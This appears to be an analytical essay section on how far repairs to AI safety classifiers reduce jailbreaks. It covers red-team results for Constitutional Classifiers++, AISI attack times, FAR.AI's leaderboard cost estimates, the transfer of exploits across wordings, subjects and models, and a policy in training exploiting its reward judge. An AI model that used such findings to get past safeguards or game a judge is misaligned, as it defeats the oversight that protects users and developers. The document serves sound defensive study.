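Further testing found two kinds of attack that worked because neither classifier saw the whole exchange. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded by having one classifier read the request and the answer together. The existing request classifier could already do this without special training. The repair addressed the reason both attacks had worked by giving the judge information it had lacked, rather than more labels.

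Two later versions mainly reduce the compute required. In both, a lightweight check screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. In the latest version, this first check reads the protected model's internal activations, and its score also counts in the final decision.

Paid attackers tested each version. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious break if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

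| Version | Attempts | Serious breaks | Breaks per million attempts | Breaks that answered all eight questions | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Cheap check first | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Cheap check using activations | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 0.050% |

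Breaks became rarer while refusals stayed low, as we would expect if retraining reduced the exploits rather than moving them, but the counts are small. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 breaks on average, with a 12 per cent chance of one or none. The three later versions together had 8 breaks in 993,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce a drop that large only 4 or 5 per cent of the time. That calculation assumes the breaks were independent, but several attackers may have used the same idea. The rewards and the questions also changed partway through the series.

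The jailbreaks also became less general. Four of the first 13 worked on every question, but none of the last six did. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks in the third version, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

The time spent on each successful break is harder to interpret because it leaves out everyone who failed. Attackers reported an average of 27 hours for universal jailbreaks of the first version and 100 hours for the only one against the second. Serious breaks of the third version took 33 hours on average, and the single break of the fourth took 30. These figures make the third and fourth versions look weaker than the second, but all the attackers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the fourth version to produce that one break.

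### What a new jailbreak costs

By December 2025, when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. That count doesn't show whether years of repairs had made systems harder to break. The testers needed only 10 minutes and a publicly known attack to break one system's safeguards against biological misuse. Breaking those of another system released six months later took a new attack and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

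The two systems may have differed in many ways, so the increase in attack time doesn't measure the effect of any single repair. Smarter models probably don't explain the increase, because AISI found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Davies (2025) calls attack time a rough measure and says attackers have become more sophisticated whenever defences improved. If so, the second system faced more sophisticated attackers than the first, and the increase in hours understates how much better its defences were.

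The research nonprofit FAR.AI estimates the cost in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. They ran these attacks against four leading models in the summer of 2026. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least three quarters of 72 harmful requests in any one of five subject areas. The cost estimates for the two models that withstood the attacks come from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

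| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

In its simplest form, the calculation divides the price of one attempt, *c*, by the share of attempts that succeed, *p*:

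$$\text{expected cost} = \frac{c}{p}$$

A repair that blocks half of the successful combinations therefore doubles the cost, even if hundreds of others still work. Cost is thus a useful measure of partial progress, but it depends on the attacker. About 6 per cent of the random attacks against Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77 per cent of the expert's.

Even if a thousand attempts all fail, the true success rate, *p*, could plausibly be as high as about 3 in 1,000. The $14,000 therefore reflects how many attacks FAR.AI tried and what they cost, as well as how strong the safeguards were. The automatic graders also missed 23.6 per cent of the successes that human reviewers recognized. If that rate held throughout, an attack had to work on about 98 per cent of the requests to score 75 per cent, so some attacks that work on 80 or 90 per cent may have gone uncounted.

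The test also left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that this was deliberate and that harder tests exist. Other test results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the omission can matter. The security vendor Penligent, summarizing OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 Sol, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing up to the model's launch. Some took only hours, although AISI had extensive inside access that ordinary users lack. OpenAI may have blocked those attacks before FAR.AI ran its test. Even so, a model that resists 1,500 fixed attacks may not resist experts who can learn from each failed attempt.

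AISI's work on the previous model, GPT-5.5, illustrates a common gap in the evidence. AISI's testers developed a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks in six hours, and OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. According to the news site The Decoder, a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The effort needed to break the safeguards is therefore known only for the version before the updates.

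The evidence of progress is better over a longer period. FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that the group's testers found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to fix them. The following summer, newer models from both companies withstood the whole leaderboard test. Timm and colleagues attribute this to more than a year of work on layers of defence. The two results are consistent with the safeguards becoming less exploitable, but they can't show by how much because the earlier tests used different attacks. They also can't separate the effect of retraining a classifier from that of adding another.

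FAR.AI seems not to have published a second round by early October 2026. In a different test, run by the security company F5, Grok 4.5 entered at the bottom of the ranking in August (F5, 2026). Grok 4.7 ranks third in a later table in F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. Weak safeguards may therefore have improved quickly, but F5's ranking doesn't show how Grok 4.7 would do against FAR.AI's attacks.

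### Moving to another wording, subject or model

Timm and colleagues rewrote published attacks instead of copying them because they expect developers to have patched the exact texts in wide circulation. In their experience, the underlying mechanism still works in a new form. The exploit has then moved within the same family, which suggests that many everyday patches cover little more than an attack's wording.

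Attacks can also move between subjects. The expert-chosen attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against its successor, Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four subjects and sometimes did worse. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon would find Grok 4.5 harder to exploit than Grok 4.3, and Davies's model harder to exploit than it is on other requests. But an attacker who would settle for any kind of harm can choose an easier subject, so whether a repair makes a model less exploitable depends partly on what the attacker wants.

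Timm and colleagues warn that an attacker refused by one model can also look for another that will help. Improving Claude's classifiers doesn't improve Grok's, so the total harm from misuse could stay the same even if retraining worked perfectly for one company. A policy in training can't switch judges, because the developer picks its judge.

Tests that count only universal jailbreaks may miss it when a repair replaces one universal jailbreak with several that each work on only a few requests. This would make long projects harder for attackers, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that narrow jailbreaks are still dangerous in high-risk subjects.

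A jailbreak can also leave the model less useful. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 per cent of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49 per cent under one attack and 32.3 per cent under another. If repairs left only attacks like these, the remaining exploits would do less harm. But Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappeared as models became more capable, so developers can't rely on it to limit harm.

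### Outside attackers and a policy in training

Repeated discoveries of new jailbreaks prove that repairs haven't removed every exploit, but there may still be fewer than before, especially if companies are paying more people to search. Better evidence is that new jailbreaks are harder to find and work on fewer requests, which suggests that the best-defended models have become less exploitable. It is less clear how far this applies to a judge that trains a policy, because the policy searches for exploits differently from people looking for jailbreaks.

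Attackers and training runs can make similar numbers of attempts. Attackers tried Anthropic's latest classifier about 198,000 times and achieved one serious break, while each of Lyu and colleagues' training runs produced 76,800 answers. At the attackers' success rate, a run of that size would contain 0.4 rewarded exploits on average. Exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' main runs never began with fewer than 1.92 rewarded exploits per step, a rate about 1,500 times as high as the attackers'. A policy that came across a flaw as rare as the one in Anthropic's classifier only by chance would thus be very unlikely to learn to exploit it.

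However, a policy in training often gets more useful feedback than an outsider attempting a jailbreak. The outsider usually learns only whether the safeguards blocked a request and, if not, what the model answered. A reward model's scores can guide a policy towards an exploit through small improvements, even if the policy would never have produced the exploit at the start. A verifier that only accepts or rejects gives much less guidance.

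Human attackers can make up for poor feedback by working out why an attempt failed, borrowing ideas from others and changing their approach completely. They also need to find a universal jailbreak only once, because they can then reuse and share it. A policy usually has to sample an exploit many times before training makes it common.

Developers increasingly automate their own search for jailbreaks. According to the trade publication Forkast, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours (about 80 years on a single GPU) looking for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. In the Go experiments, finding attacks took far more compute than retraining against them.

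The biggest difference may be whether developers can make a repair before any harm is done. A developer who notices an exploit during training can stop the run, retrain the judge and start again from an earlier copy of the policy. If nobody has used the policy's outputs, the main loss is computing time. But exploits are hard to notice during training because the judge's scores will be high.

Peng and colleagues argue that rapid repair after release works best when each failure does little harm and serious misuse would require many exchanges. It also helps if people tend to try a new jailbreak on mild requests first, or if well-meaning testers find and report it. If a single answer can cause a disaster, even a very fast repair comes too late. AISI points out that developers can't patch jailbreaks in models whose weights anyone can download.

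How hard a jailbreak is to find and how quickly it is repaired therefore have to be considered together. Suppose an attacker needs one day to find a universal jailbreak, the developer blocks it two days later, and the attacker then starts looking for another. The attacker has a working jailbreak two thirds of the time. If repairs to the classifier lengthen the search to 50 days, the share falls to about 4 per cent, although every search still succeeds. Blocking each jailbreak after one day instead of two would then halve the share, as would doubling the search time to 100 days.
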